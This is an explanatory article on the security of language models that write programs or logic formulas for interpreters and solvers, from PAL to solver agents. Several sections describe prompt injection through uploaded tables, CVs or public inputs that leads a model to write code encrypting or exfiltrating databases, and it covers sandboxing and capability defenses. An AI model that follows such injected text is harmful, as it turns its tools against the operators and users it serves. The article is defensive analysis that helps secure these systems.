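# Control-flow inversion: the security of language models that direct interpreters and solvers

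## How a language model hands reasoning to an interpreter or solver

In program-aided reasoning, a large language model (a system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) writes a program to solve a problem, and an external interpreter, such as a Python runtime, runs the program to get the answer. In a close variant, the model writes logical formulas and passes them to a solver, software that decides formal problems such as whether a set of constraints can all be true at once. Researchers developed both methods in 2022 and 2023 to make models more reliable at arithmetic and logic. The major commercial models now include some form of code execution.

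The technique also raises a security problem. In ordinary software, a developer decides in advance which operations a tool performs, but when a model writes the program, the model's output determines them. This shift, control-flow inversion, lets anyone who can influence what the model writes influence what the interpreter or solver does. The potential harm depends on which software runs the model's text and what that software can access.

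### Right steps, wrong sums

By 2022, chain-of-thought prompting was the usual way to get a language model to solve word problems. The prompt shows the model a few solutions worked out in prose, and the model then writes its own steps before answering. Models often got the steps right but made mistakes in the arithmetic. A model working in prose predicts the digits of a product the same way it predicts words, without a separate multiplication routine to call, and its predictions get worse as the numbers get longer.

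Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) isolated this failure in *PAL*. They built GSM-Hard from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The method stays the same and only the arithmetic gets harder. In 16 of the 25 cases they read by hand, the model wrote nearly identical steps for both versions. One question asks for the price of a bag after a 5% discount. When the marked price was $140, the model took 95% and wrote $133. When it was $3,921,772.07, the model again took 95% but wrote $3,730,654.07 instead of $3,725,683.47. The sample is small, and identical steps did not always lead to a wrong number (the model got a large product right in a question about onions), but the pattern fits the very low scores on GSM-Hard.

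Long calculations make things worse because errors compound. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) published a very similar method at almost the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. By their rough estimate, a model that gets each addition right with probability 0.9 gets fifty in a row right with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They also point out that prose is inefficient for expressing loops, and that models could not solve polynomial or differential equations in it.

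### One run of PAL

In PAL, short for program-aided language models, the model reads the problem and Python does the calculation. An example used throughout the paper is to work out how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each.

For mathematical problems, PAL's prompt contains eight worked examples, each a question followed by a short Python program that solves it, and ends with the new question. In chain-of-thought prompting, an example consists of a question x, the steps t and the answer y. PAL keeps x, uses the program as t, and omits y because the interpreter will supply it. Without any retraining, the model continues the pattern by writing a program for the new question.

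The bagel problem is itself one of the eight examples, so strictly speaking the researchers supplied its program and the model imitates it. A program that the model generates for a fresh question has the same form. The interpreter goes through it line by line:

| Line of the program | What happens when it runs |
|---|---|
| `money_initial = 23` | Python stores 23 |
| `bagels = 5` | Python stores 5 |
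| `bagel_cost = 3` | Python stores 3 |
| `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` | Python multiplies and stores 15 |
| `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` | Python subtracts and stores 8 |
| `print(money_left)` | Python outputs 8 |

The system executes the program once, after the model has finished writing it, and takes its output, 8, as the answer. Gao and colleagues mention that the system could also run the program in pieces and feed each result back to the model before it writes the next piece, but they used a single execution for simplicity.

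The long variable names don't affect how Python runs the code, but they help the model. Replacing them with single letters lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% that chain-of-thought scored in the same comparison.

Python does not check whether a program fits the question. In the paper's opening example, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a grocery store. The right answer is 74, and the chain-of-thought answer is 62. The model's arithmetic is correct, but it subtracted the returned loaves when it should have added them. If the model had put the same mistake into a program, the interpreter would also have returned 62.

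### Where the gain comes from

Gao and colleagues ran most of their tests on Codex, an OpenAI model for code. PAL solved 72.0% of the problems on GSM8K, against 65.6% for chain-of-thought with the same model. On GSM-Hard, PAL solved 61.2% and chain-of-thought 23.1% (the paper's running text gives 61.5% and 20.1%). GSM-Hard slightly favors PAL, because the researchers produced most of its answer key by rerunning programs PAL had written with the larger numbers substituted, though they checked 25 of these programs by hand and found them all correct. The larger numbers also made some questions nonsensical, such as one about a rink with 75 bumper cars, of which more than nine million are red. Neither flaw seems large enough to explain the 38-point gap.

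The gain in accuracy depends on running the code as well as writing it. When Gao and colleagues made the model write the program and then predict its output itself, accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 23.2%, barely above the 19.7% it reached with no working. Chen and colleagues found that adding a calculator to prose steps raised Codex's accuracy from 63.1% to 65.4%, while full programs reached 71.6%.

Newer papers support this. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including sorting, graph problems and long arithmetic. The models scored 17.2% when they reasoned in prose, 17.4% when they wrote code and simulated its execution themselves, and 48.8% when Python ran the same code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a harsher version of the test, in which two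 models could still see a successful program and its output but could not execute anything further. Their accuracy stayed below 0.5%.

So on tasks like these, a developer who stops running model-written code loses accuracy. The loss is smaller on easy sums, where stronger models need less help. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 92.0% of GSM8K in prose and 97.2% with programs, which leaves little room to show a difference on the benchmark that made PAL well known. The six models that Tong and colleagues studied were also mostly small or older, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

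### Code execution in current models

PAL used a prompt to get the model to write programs, but developers now train models to do this. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces the development from PAL to models that learn to use an interpreter through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify. Many of these models write some code, read its output and then write more, an approach that Gao and colleagues had set aside.

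In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tasks in product settings, code execution helped 11 models most with fetching complete data sets, filtering them on several conditions and adding up the results. It helped less when the difficulty was choosing the right threshold or order of actions. As in PAL, the interpreter takes over the mechanical part while the model still makes the choices.

Products differ in what model-written code can reach. *I-PTC* (2026), a paper on agents that call tools from code, distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, a hosted interpreter, such as OpenAI's code interpreter tool or Gemini's code execution tool, runs the program on the provider's servers, and the program cannot call any other tools. In the second, the program can call the application's tools directly, so it might query a database, loop over the rows and send requests without passing the intermediate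 results through the model's context. The second arrangement was more accurate than ordinary tool calling, in which the model requests one operation at a time, for every model in the comparison. This gives developers a reason to choose the arrangement in which the code can do more.

### Solvers in place of the interpreter

Gao and colleagues used a standard Python interpreter but wrote that the runtime "can be any solver, interpreter or a compiler". Within months, several groups had built versions that used a solver.

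The clearest contrast with PAL comes from Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*. They split problem-solving into parsing the question, planning the steps and executing them. A PAL program is imperative, meaning that it lists steps in the order in which they should run, so the model has to do the planning. SatLM asks the model for a declarative specification, which states what is true and leaves the steps open. Suppose the facts are x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the question asks for x − 2. The model writes down exactly that. Z3, a solver from Microsoft, finds x = 2 and y = 1, and substituting these values gives 0. In general, if Φ stands for the stated facts, V for their variables and Q for the quantity in question, the solver looks for a value a that makes this formula true:

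∀V. (Φ ⇒ Q = a)

In words, Q equals a whenever the facts hold. On ordinary GSM8K questions, SatLM and PAL-style programs scored about the same with a single sample per question (71.8% and 72.7%). On the subset that requires systems of equations, SatLM scored 69.4% and PAL-style programs 43.4%. A solver can also report that the facts contradict each other or that several answers fit, whereas an interpreter reports only that a program has crashed.

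*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) matches four kinds of problem to four tools. Pyke, a logic-programming engine, handles deduction from facts and rules, Prover9 handles first-order logic (logic with "all" and "some"), a Python constraint package handles ordering puzzles, and Z3 handles questions from the law-school admission test. If the tool rejects a formula, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again. This loop fixes syntax errors better than errors in meaning. On the law-school questions, it raised the share of GPT-4's formulas that ran from 32.6% to 39.8%, but accuracy on those that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. The overall results were good but less uniform than the paper's text suggests. With GPT-4, Logic-LM beat chain-of-thought on ordering puzzles by 87.6% to 75.3% but lost on PrOntoQA, a set of simple deductive chains, by 83.2% to 98.8%.

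*LINC* (Olausson, Gu et al., 2023) uses voting to deal with the model's unreliability. The model translates the same premises and conclusion into first-order logic ten times. Prover9 labels each translation true, false or uncertain, or rejects it for bad syntax, and the most common label becomes the answer. On ProofWriter, a synthetic dataset with many premises per question, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with LINC. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural language, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with its own chain-of-thought, a difference that was not statistically significant.

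All of these systems are fixed pipelines in which a developer's code calls the model, then the solver, and stops. *MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) describes a system without this fixed order. It builds on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. The model uses the solver through a server, which provides six tools for adding, replacing or deleting one item of an encoding (such as a variable declaration or a constraint) and for viewing, clearing or solving the encoding. The server checks every change before accepting it and returns an error if the check fails. The paper covers three backends, PySAT, Z3 and the constraint-modelling language MiniZinc. TU Wien's *Neurosymbolic AI and Solver-LLM Integration* (2025) lists a fourth, clingo.

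In a session from Szeider (2026), published in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna, and supplies a table of distances. The model uses the tools to clear the old encoding, add the constraints one by one and call the solver, a sequence of calls that no developer scripted. The solver returns an order of cities, a length of 1,564 and a flag indicating that the tour is optimal. The model then writes out the route in plain English.

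A solver interface can also contain a full interpreter. In the PySAT and Z3 modes, the encoding is Python code that the server executes. Szeider therefore runs the code in a separate process with a time limit, limits it to a small part of Python's built-in functions and libraries, and blocks access to files and the network. His later *CP-Agent* (2025) instead gives the model one general tool that runs Python in a persistent session. As with tool calling from code, the more general tool did very well. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved all 101 problems in a constraint-programming benchmark from which Szeider had first removed errors, compared with about 70% for the best fixed workflow.

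### Formalization, verdict, narration

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, give a common description of such systems. A model turns the question q into a formula φ, which is formalization. A solver decides φ and returns a verdict v, such as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A model then turns v into the answer a that the user reads, which is narration. In short:

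q → φ → v → a

The solver can attach a certificate to its verdict, which is evidence that a separate checker can verify. For a "satisfiable" verdict, the certificate can be an assignment of values, and the checker confirms that it makes every constraint true. The final answer is right if the formula given to the solver has the same verdict as the one the user intended, the solver decides it correctly, and the model's stated conclusion agrees with the solver's verdict. The certificate is evidence only for the second of these conditions.

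Narration is needed because a solver's verdict does not read like an answer. To find out whether a safety property holds, one typically asks the solver for a case that violates it. "Unsatisfiable" then means that no such case exists, so the model has to report that the property holds. Huang and Deng place Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM in this scheme, although some of them do little narration. LINC counts votes and SatLM substitutes values, both with ordinary code. Logic-LM uses either fixed rules or a model, depending on the problem. In the MCP Solver session, a model writes the whole reply. PAL needs almost no narration because the printed value is the answer. Wherever a model writes the formula or the reply, that text can be wrong, or an outsider can make it wrong, even when the solver's verdict is sound.

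### Prompt injection, authority and sandboxes

Gao and colleagues pass the model's program to Python, and neither the main text nor the appendices of the PAL paper mention isolating the program or limiting what it may do. That was reasonable in their setting, since the questions came from public benchmarks and not from attackers. Chen and colleagues warn in their limitations section that a model could generate dangerous code, such as code that deletes directories. They restricted programs to a predefined set of modules, but conceded that such a crude block might interfere with tasks other than mathematics. The omission in the PAL paper mattered more once the method was used in applications with outside users, as published vulnerabilities in PALChain, an implementation in the LangChain software library, later showed.

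Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a model receives its developer's instructions and all other material as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between commands and data. An indirect injection arrives in a document, web page or tool result, so the outsider does not need direct access to the application. In a program-aided system, injected text can change the program the model writes and therefore what the interpreter does.

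Authority is what a running process is allowed to do, such as read files or use the network. The bagel program needs almost none, because it only stores five numbers and prints one. But an operating system normally grants authority to the process regardless of the program's purpose. A Python interpreter that a user starts can usually open any file the user can open, even when it is only used to subtract 15 from 23.

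A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can do. The MCP Solver uses a simple one, a separate process with no access to files or the network. A hosted interpreter moves the code off the user's machine altogether. A sandbox doesn't make a program's result correct, so the mistaken bakery program would still return 62 inside one.

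## Who decides which operations run

A program's control flow is the choice of which operations run, in what order, and when they stop. Its data flow is how values move between them. In PAL's bagel program, the control flow is to multiply, subtract, print and stop. The data flow takes 5 and 3 into the multiplication, the resulting 15 into the subtraction, and the final 8 to the output. If bagels cost $4 instead of $3, the 15 becomes 20 and the 8 becomes 3, but the same operations run in the same order.

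Values can still affect control flow, because programs branch. A program might add up a bill and ask for a manager's approval only if the total exceeds $500. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, allow for this in their definitions for agents, systems in which a model calls tools to carry out a task. They define control flow as the selection and sequence of tool calls, and a control-flow plan as a program, written beforehand, that specifies this sequence for any values the tools may return. Under such a plan, untrusted data can affect which existing branch runs but cannot add a new one. An outsider who controls the amounts on the bill can therefore determine whether the program asks for approval, but cannot make it delete a file without changing the program itself.

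Control-flow inversion means that the model's output, rather than the developer's code, determines the tool's control flow. The phrase is descriptive, not an established term, and other researchers have their own names for much the same thing. *ENCOMPASS* (Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "program-in-control" agents, where code sets out the workflow and the model handles subtasks, with "LLM-in-control" agents, where the model decides the full sequence of operations. *CELI* (Wagner, DeCaprio and colleagues, 2024) puts control logic inside the model's prompt so that the model can work through tasks with many stages.

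Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest description of this arrangement in *LLM-as-Code*, where they call it "LLM-as-Orchestrator". The model picks a tool, supplies the arguments, reads the result and decides when the task is done. They object to this on grounds of reliability, not security. In their example, a system must fetch eight web pages, summarize each and write a report. A three-line loop visits every page exactly once, while a model that chooses each step afresh may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early. The additional security concern is that someone else may deliberately influence those choices.

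### Inversion of control and control-flow hijacking

Programmers have used the similar phrase "inversion of control" in a different sense since the 1980s. *Designing Reusable Classes* (Johnson and Foote, 1988) applies it to software frameworks, which are reusable skeletons for applications. An application normally calls library code, but a framework acts as the main program and calls the application's code. In one Smalltalk framework for user interfaces, moving the mouse into a region of the screen makes the framework run three methods in a fixed order, to initialize, loop and terminate. The application programmer can redefine what happens in the loop, but the framework controls when it runs. This moves control between two pieces of code that people wrote before the program ran, whereas in control-flow inversion part of the program doesn't exist until the model generates it.

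"Control-flow hijacking" traditionally refers to attacks that corrupt memory. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data, and an attacker uses the overwritten memory to divert execution. *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) analyzes a defense called control-flow integrity, which keeps execution on paths that a static policy permits. An attack on a program-aided system doesn't need to corrupt memory, because the Python interpreter is designed to run the programs it receives. Even an interpreter with perfect control-flow integrity would run a hostile Python program, because the interpreter's own machine code would stay on the permitted paths.

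Software security and agent security have started to share terms, which can be confusing. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt control-flow integrity to agents by requiring tool calls to stay within a plan derived from the user's instruction and other trusted information. They call an injection that changes the plan "control-flow hijacking."

### From a calculator to an agent

The table compares four ways of connecting a program, a model and a tool.

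| Arrangement | Who chooses the operation | Who supplies its arguments | Who executes it | Who decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code calling a calculator | The developer, in code | The code, from the user's input | The calculator | The developer, in code |
| Symbolic search that consults a neural network (AlphaGo) | The search program, guided by the network's scores | The search program | The search program, with the network computing the scores | The search program |
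| PAL's single execution | The model, in the program it writes | The model, from the question | The Python interpreter | The model's program ends its own loops; the surrounding code stops after one run |
| Agent that reads each result and writes the next program | The model, anew at each step | The model, from the question and earlier results | The interpreter | The model, within any limit the developer sets |

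Like PAL, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo combines neural networks with a conventional program, but in AlphaGo the conventional program decides which operations run. This search program builds a tree of possible moves and replies. One network scores possible moves by how promising they are, and another estimates who is winning. The search program uses these numbers to choose which position to examine next, and it plays a move when it reaches its search limit. A badly trained network would make AlphaGo waste time on poor moves and lose games, but it could not make AlphaGo open a file, because the search program uses the networks' numbers only to compare moves.

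*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes computer scientist Henry Kautz's well-known taxonomy of neural-symbolic hybrids, which has six types ordered by how mature the integration is. AlphaGo belongs to Type 2, written Symbolic[Neuro], in which a symbolic problem solver uses a neural network as a subroutine. The brackets mark the component that the other one calls. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) puts some recent legal-reasoning systems in the same class, including one where a language model turns text into facts and an engine for the logic language Prolog executes them.

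The summary describes Type 6, Neuro[Symbolic], as an ideal of full integration that, according to Kautz, no existing system had reached. PAL and agents therefore don't belong there, even though the notation suggests a neural network calling a symbolic tool. The types in between cover components that work in parallel, networks trained on symbolic rules, and rules encoded in a network's weights. The taxonomy describes AlphaGo's arrangement well, but it classifies systems by how their parts fit together and has no separate category for a model that writes the tool's program. Researchers have also proposed other taxonomies and have not settled on one.

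In an agent, a result can change what runs next. This can't happen in PAL, because the model finishes writing the program before Python starts. CP-Agent, which Szeider built around a single Python tool, ran Python between 1 and 28 times per problem, and no developer set the number in advance. On a puzzle in which letters stand for digits, the agent first used 20-digit integers, which overflowed the solver's number range. It then redesigned its constraints around carried digits, as in long addition, although nobody had written a branch for that case. Agents cope well with surprises because the output of one program can lead the model to write a different one, which is also why a hostile tool result can do so much harm.

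### An instruction in an expense table

Suppose a user uploads a table of travel expenses and asks an assistant for the total. The table lists a train ticket for $84, a hotel for $310 and a taxi for $26, for a total of $420. An outsider who supplied the taxi receipt has put a sentence in the description column telling the model to do something other than add up the expenses. The model may well ignore it, but what can happen if it doesn't depends on how the system is set up.

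With ordinary code, the sentence has no effect. The code adds up the amount column and treats the description as a string of characters. The outsider can still enter a false amount. Changing $26 to $260 raises the total to $654, and if the code asks for a manager's approval above $500, this selects the approval branch. The cell has altered a number and picked a path that the developer wrote. (A careless developer could paste the cell's text into a database command and let the outsider change the command, but that is an older kind of flaw and needs no language model.)

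Changing a value can do damage even when the program stays the same, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call a data-flow attack. If the developer's code emails the total to an address listed in the table, an outsider who changes the address receives the total, even though the developer intended every operation.

An arrangement like AlphaGo's would be a search program that looks for duplicate rows and uses a neural network to score how similar two rows are. If the network's input includes the descriptions, the sentence might distort a score and make the search program drop the taxi as a duplicate, which would change the total to $394. The sentence couldn't change the program itself, which can only keep or drop rows.

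In PAL, the model normally reads the whole question, which here includes the table, before it writes anything. If it follows the sentence in the cell, it may write a program that leaves out a row, prints an invented total or does something unrelated to expenses. The cell can therefore alter the program as well as the number. A developer could avoid this by showing the model only the column names and letting the finished program open the table. Python would then receive the sentence as a value, after the model had stopped writing. Some of the stronger defenses rely on this order.

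The same precaution doesn't protect an agent for long. An agent that starts with only the column names will often print a few rows to check the format of the amounts. Those rows may contain the sentence, and the model reads them before writing its next program. From then on, the cell can affect the number, the operations and how many more programs run. The agent in the letter puzzle also changed its approach after reading the output of one program and before writing another.

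### Partial cases

PAL doesn't belong clearly to either side. Szeider uses a scale that runs from fixed workflows to agents that decide when to call a tool. On that scale, PAL is a fixed workflow, which accurately describes the chain of calls but leaves out what happens during the call to Python, where the model's text determines every operation.

In PAL, Gao and colleagues therefore gave the model control of what Python did, but not of when or how often it ran. This fixed order limits an attacker somewhat, because the model can't inspect a result and try something else, so a hostile program has to work the first time. But running a program only once does little to limit the amount of work it does, since a loop can repeat an operation a million times. What the program does matters more for security than the fixed steps around it, because the program is what reads files or uses the network.

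Proof search presents the opposite difficulty. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write proofs as code, and a small core program checks them. In a solver-led search, a search program keeps a list of statements that still need proof, picks one, prompts a model for possible next steps and passes each suggestion to the proof assistant. This looks like AlphaGo, in that the search program decides when to call the model.

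Li and colleagues offer a general version of this approach for agents. In their Python framework, a developer marks points in the workflow just before calls to the model. A search algorithm saves the program's state at each point, returns to promising states, samples the model again and keeps the path with the best score. The developer's code and the search algorithm therefore determine when the model runs and which attempt is kept. But one of their test agents translates Java software into Python, so the model's output is a program. The term "program-in-control" correctly describes how that agent works, but it does not specify who controls the translated software when somebody runs it.

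In proof search, who decides which operations run depends on what the model returns. If it only ranks steps from a fixed list, as in AlphaGo, there is no inversion. If it writes a step as code that the proof assistant executes, the model determines the operations within that step, as in PAL.

StreamLLM, which Szeider also presents, falls between these cases. It asks a model for extra constraints that might speed up a solver. Ordinary code spends about ten minutes collecting suggestions, testing them on some 15 easy instances of the problem and discarding any that cause errors or slow the solver down. It then runs the best three alongside the original problem, which serves as a fallback because an added constraint may rule out valid solutions. On a scheduling puzzle called Social Golfers, one suggestion let the solver finish in three minutes on instances it had failed to solve in ten hours.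 The model can influence where the solver searches only by stating constraints.

*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a bug-finding system in which the model reads a project's source code and adds assertions to it. Assertions are conditions that must hold when the program runs, such as two channel counts being equal. A fuzzer, a tool that tries large numbers of varied inputs, then looks for an input that breaks an assertion. If it finds one, the system calls the model again to work out whether the code or the assertion is wrong. The fuzzer decides when the program runs, and the assertion, now part of the source code, runs whenever the program reaches it. An assertion that only compares two numbers is harmless, but in a language like C an assertion can contain any expression, including a function call, so the fuzzer's control over timing does not by itself limit what the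 model's text can do.

### Does the developer keep control by choosing the tool?

The developer limits which operations are possible by choosing the tool and deciding what authority its process has. For example, a model can't send email through a tool that only adds numbers. Within those limits, the model's output determines which operations run, so the model has taken over some control even though the developer could have chosen a different tool. The amount of control this gives the model varies greatly.

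At the narrow end, Qi and colleagues describe a program that asks the model which stage should come next and then branches to code that a developer has already written. Suppose there are three stages and the program allows at most five steps. The number of possible sequences is

3 + 3² + 3³ + 3⁴ + 3⁵ = 363

A developer can read the code for all three stages and could test every sequence. The model chooses the order, so there is some inversion, but it can only run code that somebody has reviewed. A general Python interpreter accepts any valid Python program, and no developer can review all of those in advance. A developer who gives the model an interpreter therefore approves these programs without seeing them.

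The number of tools does not reliably show how much control a developer has given the model. CP-Agent's single Python tool leaves far more decisions to the model than the MCP Solver's six narrow tools do.

Developers accept this partly because it works, as CP-Agent's perfect score on its benchmark suggests. Qi and colleagues instead kept their agent's main loop in ordinary code. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the agent completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps using Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two systems probably differ in other ways too, so who runs the loop may not explain the whole gap. The result is still decent evidence that keeping control in code need not reduce accuracy when a task has a known structure. Qi and colleagues limit their claim to such tasks, and accept that putting a model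 in charge may work better for open-ended work such as brainstorming, where nobody can write down the steps beforehand.

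## Why a trusted tool obeys a hijacked model

A Python interpreter or a solver can work exactly as its makers intended and still carry out an outsider's plan, because it acts on whatever text the model sends it. A hijacked model is one whose output currently serves an outsider's aim and not the user's or developer's. The argument that program-aided systems in general carry this risk runs as follows:

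1. The model reads text that outsiders can write.
2. That text can change the program the model writes.
3. The tool runs any well-formed program, regardless of whose purpose it serves.
4. The process that runs the tool has authority beyond calculation.
5. Therefore an outsider can exercise that authority.

The conclusion covers what an outsider can do, but not how often an attempt succeeds. It also depends on all four premises, and the first did not hold in the PAL experiments, where no attacker supplied the questions.

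### A calculator on a public website

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) describes a hypothetical system that satisfies every premise. Its guidance for companies and public authorities, *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2023; version 2.0, January 2025), presents a web application for complex mathematics that is essentially PAL with a public input box. A user types a problem in ordinary language, and the application forwards it to a language model. The model writes code, and the application runs it and shows the user the result.

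An attacker words an input so that the model writes the code the attacker wants, and the application runs it like any other program. The guidance gives two examples, code that encrypts a connected database and code that returns the database's contents to the attacker. This is called remote code execution, an outsider's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine. The scenario is hypothetical, but this application design is common.

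The model can read text written by an outsider whether or not the user is the attacker. On a public website, users are outsiders to the operator, so an attacker can be a user and doesn't need to plant a document. In the expense-table example, the user was honest, but someone else had written one cell.

Text can change the program because a model has no firm boundary between commands and data. Alt and colleagues point out that this can go wrong even without an attacker, for instance when a model summarizing a web page acts on an imperative sentence in it. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave an example of a deliberate attack in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A job candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it, and a recruitment system asks a model to score the CV.

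Another difficulty with the calculator is that the program is supposed to depend on what the user types. A developer who stopped the user's words from changing the program would remove the product's function.

Tools do check what they receive, but mostly for errors. Szeider's *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* describes in detail the 2025 version of the MCP Solver, which validated each change to an encoding. The solver also came with instructions for the model to review the result, and in particular to check that every constraint behind an "unsatisfiable" verdict had a basis in the problem statement. That review catches bad encodings after the solver has run. *CPUNeSy* (2026) describes much of the research since Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM as an effort to deal with faulty translations, often through loops that validate and repair a formula. Such loops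 make the tool more likely to receive a correct program, but they give it no information about who wanted that program.

The BSI guidance classes the mathematics application as a misuse of the model rather than an attack on it, because in cases of misuse "the model operates in its original function". The model writes code on request, as intended, and the harm comes from running that code in a process connected to a database. The guidance lists nine countermeasures for this risk. Most, such as further training, input filters and access limits, concern the model, its input or who may use it. Another is to check the model's output before using it. Only limiting the application's rights to the necessary minimum still helps once a hostile program is running.

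### Hardy's compiler

A confused deputy is security researchers' term for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a license to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing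 information.

The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed the user's authority for the debugging output and the license for the statistics. When it opened a file, it could not specify which one it meant to use.

The obvious repairs have drawbacks. The compiler could refuse to write to SYSX at a user's request, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability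 for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the output there.

The story carries over to program-aided reasoning fairly directly:

| At Tymshare | In a program-aided system |
|---|---|
| The user who named the billing file | The outsider whose text the model reads |
| The file name | The program the model writes |
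| The compiler | The application, made up of model and interpreter |
| The license to write in SYSX | The authority of the interpreter's process |
| The billing file | Any file, database or password the process can reach |

Security writers often call the model itself the deputy, as *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) does for some applications in which a model can use tools. In a program-aided system, the term fits the whole application better, because the model chooses the operations while the interpreter's process holds the authority. Without tools, the model can only produce text, and an outsider can't influence the program if the interpreter runs only the developer's code.

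The comparison probably understates the modern problem. Tymshare's user controlled only a file name, and the compiler's own code still determined what it wrote and when. An outsider who hijacks a model may control the entire program. Capabilities also suited the compiler because its code wrote statistics in one place and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's request and the outsider's sentence as one text, and both can affect the same line of the program. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and argues that developers can fix a classic confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a model.

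Capabilities can still help on the interpreter's side. If a process holds a handle to one expense file and has no other access, it cannot open a payroll file, whatever program the model writes.

Hardy also observes that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its license. Similarly, a few lines in a PAL-style application that run model-written arithmetic may be harmless for months, then become a vulnerability when somebody gives the process a database password, even if nobody edits those lines.

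### Soundness and authorization

People have good reasons to call solvers and interpreters trusted, but the word covers two separate properties, soundness and authorization. A tool is sound if it computes correctly. For example, a sound solver returns "unsatisfiable" only when no values meet all the constraints. An action is authorized if the system's owner wants it. Comparing a tool's output with its input can show that the tool computed correctly, but not whether the owner wants the action.

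Suppose the owner of the expense assistant asks for the total and Python returns $420. The result is correct and the action is authorized. If a hijacked model instead writes a program that prints the payroll file, Python will still print it accurately, but the action is unauthorized. If the owner asks for the total and a faulty calculator returns $421, the action is authorized but the result is wrong.

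TU Wien describes the MCP Solver as adding "symbolic correctness guarantees" to a language model. These guarantees concern soundness, which a certificate also supports. Neither covers what else a model-written program does before or after it calls the solver. An unauthorized program could produce an optimal schedule with a valid certificate. Tymshare's compiler was also sound in this sense when it overwrote the billing file with correct debugging information.

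In May 2026, Microsoft published details of two vulnerabilities, since fixed, in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. It blamed the framework and its tools for trusting the model's output, since the model had worked as designed by turning language into tool calls. Microsoft concluded that a model is not a security boundary and that developers must treat any tool parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

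### How much authority each tool language gives

The premise that the process has authority beyond calculation is true of some systems and false of others. It depends on the tool's language as well as on the process's permissions. Let L be the set of operations that the language can express, and A the set that the process has permission to perform. The most an outsider can do through the tool is then

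L ∩ A

which means the operations that belong to both sets. A Python program in a process without files or a network has a large L and a small A. A pocket-calculator program running on a server under an administrator's account has a small L and a large A. Either one can be safe, provided the developer is right about which set is small.

Arithmetic expressions have the smallest L. A tool that reads `15 * 4 + 2` with its own parser and returns 62 has no operation for opening a file. An outsider could make it return a misleading number or run a long calculation, but could not make it do anything else.

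This is only true if the tool has its own parser. If a developer passes the expression to Python for evaluation, L becomes whatever a Python expression can do, even if the expected input is short. One of the Semantic Kernel vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-26030, came from this kind of mistake. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated it with a hotel finder in which the model supplied the name of a city. The framework's default search filter inserted that name into a Python expression and evaluated the result, so a parameter meant for a city name could contain code. The framework's developers had added a check to prevent this, but it was insufficient. They fixed the flaw in version 1.39.4 of the Python package.

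Some solver pipelines pass formulas as text. LINC does this with Prover9, and Pan and colleagues' Logic-LM does it with Prover9 and Pyke. In *Text2Model* (2026), the language model writes MiniZinc, which a compiler converts into a simpler language that many solvers accept. MiniZinc also keeps a problem's structure and the data for a particular case in separate files. In principle, a developer could use this separation to keep untrusted data away from the language model, much like the earlier precaution of showing it only a table's column names.

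Languages like these are designed to state variables and constraints, so L is usually far smaller than it is for Python. A given format may still have other commands, so a developer has to check its documentation.

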